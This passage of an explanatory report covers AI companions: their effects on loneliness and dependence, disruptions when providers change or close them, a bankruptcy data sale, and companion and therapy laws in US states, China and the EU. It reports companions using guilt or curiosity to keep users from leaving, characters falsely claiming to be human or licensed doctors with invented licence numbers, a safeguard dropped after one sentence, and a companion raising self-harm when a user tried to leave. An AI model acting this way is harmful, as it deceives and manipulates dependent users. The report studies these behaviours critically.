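Companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to companions, describes an experiment in which talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. In another study, daily texting with a companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A companion may therefore help someone who has nobody to text, but it may be a poor replacement for human contact when that is available.

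Longer-term effects are harder to determine. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

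By the end of Fang and colleagues' study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether the chatbot caused either change or whether something else did, such as holidays or the season.

The people who used ChatGPT most each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than the others. This doesn't show that heavy use harms people, because the participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. If a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, for example, the break-up may make her both feel lonelier and spend more time with the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the study.

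Participants who trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend were more dependent on it. But the researchers measured these perceptions only at the end, so dependence might have increased trust as easily as trust increased dependence. People who had used companion apps before the study were also more dependent, perhaps because such apps appeal to people who get attached easily.

The randomly assigned conditions are better evidence of cause and effect. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but less emotionally dependent. Among heavier users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. These results don't fit the idea that intimate talk creates attachment and practical talk prevents it, so a separate advice tool might also make some people dependent. The comparisons are still not fully reliable, because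 the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned conditions had influenced.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment can support a firmer conclusion because they randomly chose who gave up AI for two weeks. They found that using AI mostly for practical tasks made people a little lonelier, perhaps because they no longer asked a colleague or neighbour for help. A companion might still relieve a user's loneliness after each conversation, even if the user has fewer people to talk to over the months.

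None of these trials measured whether attached users follow advice more readily, an assumption behind much of the worry about companions that give advice. Fang and colleagues' four main outcomes were loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, and a person could score highly on dependence without following any of the chatbot's recommendations.

Researchers could test whether closeness to an assistant makes people less careful without endangering anyone. They could randomly assign people a warm or a plain assistant for two months, then have both assistants make the same slightly inferior recommendation, for example a savings account when a slightly better one is easy to find. If more users of the warm assistant took the worse account without looking further, that would be good evidence that closeness has this effect.

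### When users say goodbye

A user who wants a second opinion has to leave the conversation first, and some companions discourage this. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when someone says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two people independently judged the replies.

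The judges found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. In some replies the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, in others it suggested that it would suffer, and in some it described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion can let people leave without manipulating them, but one app isn't enough to establish that the business model made the difference.

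To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly varied its reply, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
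| A plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. Curiosity and anger helped explain this, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people replied after a manipulative message. In about three quarters of these, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely. One person promised to come back after eight that evening.

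Even the most effective tactic kept people for less than a minute and a half longer, a trivial loss of time on one evening. But they had met the companion only fifteen minutes earlier. Guilt didn't help explain why they stayed, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt after so short an acquaintance. Someone who has talked to the same character for a year might feel guiltier and stay longer. Nobody in the study was asking for advice, so it can't show whether a companion would also discourage a user from ringing his doctor.

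In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A provider that wanted to keep users without annoying them might therefore prefer to hint that there is one more thing to say, which was also the most effective tactic.

A therapist who regularly pleaded with clients to stay when they said "I have to go" would be putting her own needs first. She would be doing much the same if she prolonged therapy that a client no longer needed, which psychologists' rules forbid.

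### How a provider ends the relationship

The American Psychological Association's code also covers endings that the client didn't choose. Psychologists must make reasonable efforts to plan for interruptions such as their own illness or retirement. Before ending therapy, they normally discuss the ending with the client and suggest other therapists where appropriate.

Replika's provider removed erotic role-play in February 2023. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which compares this case with others, records that the company gave users no advance notice and no practical help with the change. Although users could still talk to their companions, an earlier study by De Freitas and others found that some felt the companion had become somebody else, mourned it and suffered worse mental health.

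The comparison with therapy shows what was missing from the way the erotic role-play ended. A psychologist who realised that part of a treatment was inappropriate would have to stop it, but she would also explain why and help the client deal with the change. The comparison is not an argument for keeping the role-play, because a therapist could never have offered it.

Replika was not unusual. Do and colleagues collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a provider withdrew a companion or changed it in ways that disrupted people's relationships with it. Users had no adequate warning in 20 of these cases, and in 22 the provider offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, a refund or a chance to say goodbye. Soulmate, a companion app, gave users about a week's notice before it shut down but no help with the transition.

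Users can lose access to a chatbot even when there is evidence that it works. Grohol describes a randomised trial in which Woebot, a mental health chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression in young adults within two weeks. Woebot is among the services on Do and colleagues' list that have since closed.

The researchers then analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments from companion users' forums, covering 19 of the 30 cases. Language expressing anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts became more common as soon as a disruption began. For several kinds of distress, the immediate response was worse if the change removed something that had sustained the relationship, or if the provider gave no help with the transition.

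Do and colleagues used other forums to control for general trends, but their method can't show how the average user fared. Software classified the language of the posts, and no clinician assessed the people who wrote them. Upset users may also post more than contented ones, so distress in a forum's posts can rise even if most users are fine.

Some of the distress is probably avoidable. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. A provider can easily give notice unless it has to shut down overnight.

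Half of the 30 disruptions happened at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons, so a rule separating companionship from advice could also disrupt users' lives. If a regulator barred AI companions from discussing medicines with only a few days' notice, some users would lose a confidant's help, and the rule could hurt the people it was meant to protect. A few months' notice and a list of other places to ask would reduce that risk.

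### Secrets in a bankruptcy

Psychologists have a primary duty to protect what clients tell them, though the law sometimes requires or permits disclosure. They must also plan in advance how to transfer records and keep them confidential if they leave their practice. A client can therefore expect his secrets to stay protected after the relationship ends.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, an American procedure that lets a business reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision. Phillips, who teaches technology law at the University of Leicester, warned in *The Ticker Tape* that a buyer might acquire or license the company's vast collection of sensitive conversations, some of them with very young users. Phillips compares the case with 23andMe, a genetic testing company that also went bankrupt while holding intimate data about its customers.

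Forty-two state attorneys general shared the concern and objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for accounts and data belonging to users under 18.

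The exclusion protects children's conversations from the new owner, but not adults'. Suppose the man had told a Character.AI companion about his drinking and credit card debts. He chose to tell a character run by one company, and another company would now hold what he said. The new owner might treat it just as carefully, or it might have a business that could make more money from a list of people in debt than the first company could.

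He may not have known he was confiding in a machine. Grohol argues that people open up to a machine because it won't judge them, but that reason applies only if they know it is a machine. When Phillips asked characters on several companion apps whether they were human, some said they were, including two on Character.AI.

Privacy and continuity are hard to reconcile in a bankruptcy sale. If the company deletes the conversations, nobody can misuse them, but the companion no longer remembers its user. People who mourned a change to Replika's behaviour would probably mourn that too. This is less of a problem in therapy, because a client can tell a new therapist what he remembers and start again.

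A company could ask each adult before the transfer whether to move his conversations, delete them or send him a copy. The buyer would probably pay less for a platform whose users could withdraw their data, and the company's creditors might object. A therapist's creditors, however, have no right to force the sale of her clients' secrets.

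## What laws and company policies already require

A psychologist can lose her licence for exploiting a client, but companies that provide AI companions hold no such licence, so their duties come mainly from statutes, lawsuits and their own policies. Most of the statutes are very recent. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how companion chatbots went from a "low-risk" kind of AI to a target of rapid regulation within about six months, after a series of deaths and other tragedies.

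In the United States, most regulation of AI companions has come from the states. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve companion laws that states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

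These laws, and others that bear on companions, cover several subjects:

| Subject | Typical requirement | Whom it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Users must learn that they are talking to an AI | Adults and minors |
| Professional titles | A chatbot may not pose as a therapist or doctor | Adults and minors |
| Therapy | Nobody may present a chatbot as psychotherapy | Adults and minors |
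| Crises | The provider must detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help | Adults and minors |
| Manipulation and dependence | The chatbot may not use guilt or rewards to keep users talking | Mostly minors in the US, all users in China |
| Conflicts of interest | The provider must label advertisements and may not base them on what users say | Users of mental health chatbots in Utah |

Most of the twelve companion laws apply only to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business tools and other narrow uses. This broader definition probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, which was far more popular than Character.AI among companion users in the Elon survey.

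### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

All twelve laws require this disclosure, but they differ on when and how often. Washington also requires providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Several other states apply that rule only when the user is a minor.

Colorado has proposed some of the most detailed requirements. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require providers to show adults a notice at the start of the first conversation each day and at least every three hours in a continuing one. A provider could instead keep a notice on the screen throughout, in lettering at least as large as any other text. The chatbot would also have to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asked. The department's *Notice of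 Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a hearing for 26 October, and the draft rules would take effect on 1 January 2027.

Rules requiring companions to disclose that they are AI would help users whose companions claim to be human, as some did when Phillips asked. They would do less to improve how people use advice, since knowing that a reply came from an AI didn't protect people from flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The man with the credit card debts also wouldn't learn from a reminder every three hours that a lender was paying his companion's provider.

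### Claims to be a doctor

Pennsylvania has used a much older kind of law, the ban on practising medicine without a licence, against Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

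The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold licences in the United Kingdom and Pennsylvania. It gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

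According to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026), Pennsylvania wants a court to order an AI company to stop its chatbots from unlawfully practising medicine. The state doesn't have to prove that a chatbot hurt anyone, because the licensing law lets courts stop unlicensed practice without evidence of injury. This makes the case easier to bring than a claim for damages.

But a ruling against characters that pose as doctors might not stop characters that act as friends from discussing antidepressants with users. Athni (2026), writing about the case in a medical journal, notes a wider debate over whether systems with no fiduciary duty should fill the same role as medical professionals.

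The lawsuit came from a state task force that had been looking for misleading chatbots since February. *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania officials called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind announced by an American governor.

Spotlight PA, a nonprofit news organisation, then ran a similar test on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots on other sites. Its reporter chose or created a doctor character where possible, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie, gave the number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

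The Replika character at first said it couldn't give advice and suggested seeing a healthcare provider. After the reporter told the character that it was a doctor, it supplied a licence number. A safeguard that users can remove with one sentence gives little protection to those who want their companion to act as a doctor.

The test doesn't show how often ordinary users hear such claims, since the reporter went looking for them. Kindroid replied that a model asked to play a physician will invent a licence number just as it would invent a patient's history. That defence is reasonable when the user wrote the character and knows it is fiction, but weaker for Emilie or Dr. Jenna, because thousands of people who didn't write these characters have met them. The sites carry disclaimers, but Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she wasn't convinced that they get through to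 users.

Several of the companion laws forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals. Colorado also forbids them to pose as other health professionals, lawyers or dietitians, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The Colorado Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics told legislators that its members' work affects chronic disease and interactions with medicines.

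Under the draft rules, Colorado officials would consider whether a provider had reasonable controls to stop users from giving characters misleading names that include words such as "therapist", "doctor" or "lawyer". The list does not include financial advisers, so a character that called itself a certified financial planner wouldn't break this rule, though it might break other laws against deception.

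### Therapy and crises

Published counts of state laws on AI therapy differ. Tobey and colleagues list at least eight states with laws devoted to mental health chatbots: Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, leaves out Utah and Delaware but adds Colorado. Together, the two lists cover nine states, and Ruder classes the laws in seven of them as bans.

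The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) is only loosely a "ban". It took effect on 12 August, according to the Colorado House Democrats. Under part of the law, licensed therapists may not let an AI system hold a therapeutic conversation with a client unless they take part in real time, and they must approve any treatment plan the AI produces.

The other part of the law bars anyone from representing an AI system as providing psychotherapy or suggesting that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services. It also bars anyone from leading users to believe that their data has the same protection as what they tell a therapist. The law exempts tools for coaching, journaling, mood tracking and similar purposes if they don't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they are not a substitute for clinical care.

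A therapist in Denver may not leave a client alone with a chatbot that comforts him as part of his treatment, but a companion company can let a character comfort the same man all night, as long as nobody presents this as therapy. The law counts reassurance and empathy for someone in distress as therapeutic communication only in a clinical or professional setting. The distinction makes some sense, because the client went to the therapist for treatment, but a man who can't get an appointment may rely on the companion just as heavily.

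The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) regulates mental health chatbots without banning them. A supplier must disclose that the chatbot is an AI before someone first uses it, and again if that person returns after more than seven days. The supplier may not sell users' messages or share them with third parties, with a few exceptions, such as contractors that help run the service. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

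Utah's law covers a chatbot whose conversations resemble those with a therapist if a reasonable person would believe that it can help manage a mental health condition, even if its supplier calls it a friend. A companion that talks with a depressed man every evening might therefore qualify. Utah also requires people in regulated occupations to disclose when a client is dealing with generative AI in a high-risk interaction, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

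All twelve companion laws also require providers to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Some states extend this to eating disorders, violence towards others or severe emotional crises. Oregon requires providers to draw on clinical expertise when deciding how the chatbot should respond to a user who is still suicidal after receiving a crisis line number.

These rules protect adults and address the most serious danger. But a man who calmly asks whether he can stop his antidepressants shows no sign of a crisis. His withdrawal symptoms or relapse would come weeks after the bad advice.

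### Manipulation and dependence

All of the twelve companion laws except New York's and Rhode Island's have extra protections for minors. These generally require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent emotional manipulation and dependence, for example by not letting a chatbot discourage a teenager from asking an adult for help. Connecticut goes further and, with narrow exceptions, forbids companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably provide mental health services.

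Colorado's draft rules list behaviour that providers should test for, such as encouraging a child to keep conversations secret, implying that only the chatbot can understand the child, and expressing loneliness or guilt to keep the child talking. De Freitas and colleagues found that similar tactics work on adults. But the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), lists the ban on simulated emotional dependence among the duties that apply when a provider knows the user is a minor.

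Lawmakers have reasons to treat adults differently from minors. An adult may choose a companion that says it misses him, just as he may read romances or go to sad films. A state ban on such talk would interfere with his private life and possibly his right to free speech. The therapy codes give less weight to an adult's choice, but they apply only to people who have become clients.

China does protect adults. Its Interim Measures for companion services took effect on 15 July 2026, as the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes several provisions that apply whatever the user's age:

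- Providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships.
- They may not use emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their own interests.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation.
- When a user faces a serious danger, which includes a major loss of property, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

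The second provision is the most relevant to companions that give advice. If a character told the man that taking a particular loan would prove he trusted it, the provider would probably be in breach. The rule on leaving would forbid most of the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Where possible, providers must also give notice before they close a service, though a partial change like Replika's in 2023 might not count as a closure.

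The fines are small, however. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a problem faces a fine of roughly $1,500 to $15,000, although the authorities can also order it to stop the service. Fines rise to about $30,000 if the violation endangers people's lives or health. The measures also exclude question-and-answer tools and work assistants that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction, so it is unclear how they apply to a general assistant that someone treats as a friend.

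The European Union's AI Act has a broader but more demanding test. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers adults and could apply to advice about both medicines and loans. But a regulator would have to show that the technique impaired the man's ability to make an informed decision and led him to one he wouldn't otherwise have made. The ban probably wouldn't cover a companion that agrees with him a little too often.

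### Who pays for a recommendation

Utah's law on mental health chatbots is unusual because it directly addresses conflicts of interest. A chatbot may advertise a product in a conversation only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or agreement to recommend the product. The chatbot's supplier also may not use what the user has said to choose which product to advertise or how to present it.

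The restriction also covers advertisements for products unrelated to health. If the man's companion counted as a mental health chatbot, its supplier could not use his mention of his debts as a reason to show him a lender's advertisement. ChatGPT chooses advertisements by the topic of the current conversation, which would break this rule if ChatGPT fell under the law.

The limit on using what people say probably protects them better than the labelling requirement. Labels and a warning did little to change people's choices in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books. A supplier that can't use the man's messages can't find out that tonight is a good time to sell him a loan. But the law lets a chatbot recommend a sponsor's product if it discloses the arrangement, a practice that counsellors' rules on referral fees forbid.

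### When a chatbot becomes an investment adviser

American law imposes a duty of loyalty on investment advisers. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any person or company in the business of advising others, for compensation, about securities such as shares, bonds and funds. A monthly subscription could count as compensation, so a provider whose chatbot told paying users which fund to buy might qualify as an adviser and owe them this duty.

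The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation from its definition of "investment adviser". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to a man who sold investment newsletters after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked his company's registration as an adviser. His advice was impersonal because every subscriber received the same newsletter, regardless of their portfolio.

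A chatbot that explains index funds is similar to a newsletter, but one that reads a user's balances, remembers that he wants to buy a house and tells him to sell his shares is much more like an adviser. Companions fit the exclusion especially poorly because they offer a personal relationship. But the Court decided *Lowe* long before such products existed, and a judge could draw the line in several places. A disclaimer may help a provider, but it wouldn't settle whether the Act applies, because that depends on what the business does.

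Even a clear answer would leave out much of what people ask. Credit card debts and ordinary personal loans are not normally securities, so a companion could recommend a very bad loan without becoming an investment adviser. Other laws require lenders to disclose the cost of credit, but they don't make a chatbot that suggests a loan the borrower's fiduciary.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, rather than just disclose them. Critics objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and brokers and advisers remain under their existing duties. The rule would not have applied to a chatbot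 provider that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

British law covers more of the man's problem. A firm generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority to recommend a particular investment or to advise borrowers, as a business, on how to pay off particular debts. A companion that only explained how interest works would be giving information, but one that told the man to clear his cards with a new loan could be giving regulated advice. In the European Union, the rules on investment advice apply to personal recommendations about financial products such as shares and funds, not to general recommendations to the public. In all three places, using personal details makes the rules on advice more likely to apply.

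### What the companies promise

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's September 2025 policy treats health and finance as high-risk fields. Businesses that use its models to advise consumers in these fields must have a qualified professional review the advice and must disclose the role of AI.

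These policies mainly restrict people who use the models to advise others. They don't stop a subscriber from asking about his own medication or using either company's personal finance feature. A business that used Claude to advise him on his savings would need a professional to check the advice, but he can ask Claude himself without that check.

Companion apps rely more on saying they aren't advisers. Replika told White that it "is not a medical triage service", and that people come to it to talk through what is going on in their lives. Kindroid's terms describe its products as entertainment that doesn't offer medical advice. Yet characters on both services gave false medical licence numbers in Spotlight PA's test. A psychologist couldn't avoid her profession's rules by telling a client that their sessions were only for entertainment.

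Company rules can go beyond the law. Fraser and colleagues compared OpenAI's safety measures with the Australian, New York and Californian rules. They called the company's approach to unhealthy relationships with chatbots "world-leading", but found that it offered little accountability or transparency. A company can rewrite its policies at any time, as OpenAI has done with its advertising rules.

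### An adult's companion that also advises

In 2027, AI companions in Colorado will have to disclose that they are AI and refer users who talk of suicide to help, and they may not claim to be equivalent to a doctor. But the state's chatbot law doesn't require providers to check whether a friendly persona makes medical answers worse, or to avoid making adults dependent. It also doesn't prohibit providers from taking a lender's money for a recommendation.

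Colorado regulates automated decisions about people. Its draft rules would entitle a customer to an explanation if a bank used an automated system to close their account and the system materially influenced the decision. The customer has no matching right when an AI companion persuades them to open an account, because they make that decision themselves.

China's measures come closest to covering companions that give advice, because they forbid emotional manipulation that leads adults into harmful decisions. But they don't set a standard for the advice itself or require a companion to put the user's interests first. Utah's law limits the influence of sponsors, but only on mental health chatbots. The medical and therapy codes restrict human professionals from advising their friends, but no statute described here places a similar restriction on AI companions for adults.

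Fraser and colleagues think this kind of regulation focuses too much on particular harms and on narrow ideas of who is vulnerable, and doesn't address the power that providers gain from controlling an intimate relationship. They propose a general duty of care to limit that power. An article in Just Security similarly argues that the risks affect people of every age and that the United States should ideally regulate them at the federal level.

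Until legislators act, courts may have to decide what AI companies owe adult users. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. He would have to show that the advice caused the delay. His complaint doesn't depend on ChatGPT having claimed to be a doctor. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to consider whether the spiritual guidance made him more willing to trust the medical advice.

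## Applying the rules one by one

Legislators have not extended the professions' rules to companion assistants, and some of those rules fit software badly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) offers one way to decide how far the rules should apply. The more a chatbot looks or behaves like a licensed therapist, the more therapists can expect it to meet their profession's ethical standards. The guidance covers only chatbots that a therapist recommends to a patient, but the idea is also useful for companions, which may shift from resembling a therapist to resembling a girlfriend within an hour.

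Some professional boundary rules guard against dangers that an AI may not pose, so an AI companion's resemblance to a professional isn't enough to show which rules are worth copying. The table lists seven rules, each with its closest equivalent for a companion assistant.

| Professional rule | Danger it guards against | Does the danger exist with an AI? | Closest equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
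| No sex with clients | An adviser exploits a dependent person | Partly: the AI has no desires, but its provider can profit from the attachment | Romantic characters don't advise on health or money, or can't use affection to sway a decision |
| Objectivity test | Attachment distorts the advice | Yes, through training, persona or memory | The provider tests the advice with and without the persona and history |
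| Limits on financial entanglement | The adviser gains when the client loses | Yes, but the provider is the one who gains | No payments that depend on what the user chooses |
| Informed consent | Clients accept risks they don't understand | Yes, especially once they are attached | A short notice before the first piece of advice, and a real option to refuse |
| Referral | The adviser is out of his depth or too close | Yes | A handover to a particular service, with the relevant facts |
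| Outside supervision | Advisers overlook their own mistakes | Yes, and one fault can affect every user | Independent audits of instructions, payments and answers |
| Duties on ending care | The adviser abandons clients or keeps them too long | Yes, both | No pressure to stay, and notice and help before a closure |

### Romance and objectivity

The ban on sex protects clients from an adviser who has power over them and wants something for himself. An AI companion has no such wants, and the research on therapists' patients doesn't show that erotic role-play with software does similar harm. But romance can still get in the way of advice. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, one participant complained that her companion made every topic sexual. If it did that when she asked about a lump in her breast, she would have to get advice elsewhere.

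People usually begin a romance with an AI companion before they ask it a medical question, so the nearest professional rule is the one that bars psychologists from treating their former sexual partners. Supporters of separation would copy this rule by barring romantic characters from advising on health or money, except in an emergency. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, also recommends stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic partner, though people who post about their companions may not be typical users.

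A duty of loyalty would allow a companion to be both lover and adviser, but the provider couldn't let it use affection to influence the user's decisions, for example by sulking until the user agreed. People who support the idea of an expert friend would also allow both roles.

Psychologists also have to judge whether a second relationship is likely to impair their objectivity. A provider can measure this. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models short profiles of invented users. An AI judge then compared pairs of replies, one written with a profile and one without, so a score of 50% would mean that the profile made no difference.

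When the user asked for personal advice, the judge found the personalised reply more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of pairs. When the user disagreed with the model in a debate, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 73% of pairs. Knowing about the user seemed to make the models more critical as advisers and more easily swayed as equals in a debate. A companion assistant is both adviser and equal, and the experiment doesn't show which tendency would be stronger when someone asks it for advice as they would ask a friend.

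Supporters of separation assume that the friend's tendency to give in will often be stronger. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to find and correct any problem. Supporters of the expert friend would reply, "Compared to what?", since some users have nobody else to ask. *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots* (Kusterbeck, 2025) quotes the ethicist Amitabha Palmer asking that question.

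### Money and consent

The limits on financial entanglement are the easiest to adapt. A companion can't borrow a user's savings, but its provider can earn a commission on where the user invests them. The equivalent rule would ban payments to the provider that depend on the user's choice. People who want companions to give expert advice have as much reason as anyone to support this ban, since a companion whose provider earns commissions is partly selling to the user. Separating companionship from advice wouldn't by itself remove the commissions.

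Informed consent is harder to arrange. A therapist can explain the risks before treatment starts, but a user may start by making small talk with a companion and ask about a medicine a year later. The provider could use a notice at that point to explain who pays it, how accurate the character's advice was in tests, and who can read the conversation. But by then some users will be too attached to the character to consider going elsewhere.

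Users also need to be able to say no without losing the companion. Utah's guidance tells therapists to let patients refuse AI tools or withdraw their consent at any time, and to try to treat them without the tools. Polgar and Ferentinos similarly recommend, in *AI Companions* from the organisation All Tech Is Human, that users keep the service if they refuse further uses of their data.

The three views differ on how much a user's consent can excuse. Supporters of the expert friend hold that an adult who understands the risks may take advice from anyone they like. Supporters of loyalty let informed users accept some conflicts of interest, and supporters of separation give consent the least weight.

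### Referral, supervision and endings

Telling someone to see a professional may not help them, and a chatbot that does so curtly could score well on one test and badly on another. *INTIMA* (2025), a set of tests for companionship behaviour, counts it as good boundary-keeping when a chatbot acknowledges that it can't replace a trained professional. *CompanionBench* (2026) gives its lowest score to a cold refusal such as "I'm just an AI, please consult a professional", and its highest to a reply that warmly declines the clinical role and directs the user to help when necessary.

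To make a referral useful, the companion would name a service the user can afford and, with the user's permission, pass on the relevant facts. It could ask the next evening whether the user had called. Separation would require a referral for every substantial question about health or money. Under the other two views, the companion would refer the user only for questions it can't answer well, as a sensible friend would.

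Outside supervision may work better for software than for people. A therapist's supervisor usually depends on the therapist's account of a session, while an auditor can read a companion's exact words. An audit can also find a fault that affects a million users. But it may expose intimate conversations to strangers, so auditors should use volunteers' chats or invented ones where they can. Polgar and Ferentinos recommend independent audits and a way for users to seek redress. All three views need such checks, whether to confirm that a companion hands questions over, that nobody pays for its recommendations, or that the expert friend is an expert.

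The duties on ending care protect clients from advisers who abandon them or try to keep them from leaving. Providers have done both, by withdrawing companions without notice and by designing goodbyes that keep people talking. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* wanted to leave a companion that had become possessive, and it responded by mentioning self-harm and suicide. She told the researchers she was scared to try another AI relationship.

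*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests ending relationships with AI companions more gently, for example with a story in which the companion leaves to explore other activities. This might spare the user some guilt, but it could also feel like rejection, and a therapist wouldn't make up a story to end treatment. It would be simpler to let the user leave at the first goodbye and offer a copy of the conversations.

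Psychologists must also end therapy that a client no longer needs. Few people expect a friend to end a friendship for that reason, so supporters of the expert friend would reject the rule for companionship. Separating advice from companionship has an advantage here, because the advice can end when the problem is solved while the companionship continues.

### A romantic companion and an antidepressant

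Suppose a woman has had a romantic AI companion for two years. She tells it that she has felt well since the spring, that her antidepressant has dulled her interest in sex, and that she doesn't need the tablets now that she has the companion. She asks whether she can stop taking them tonight.

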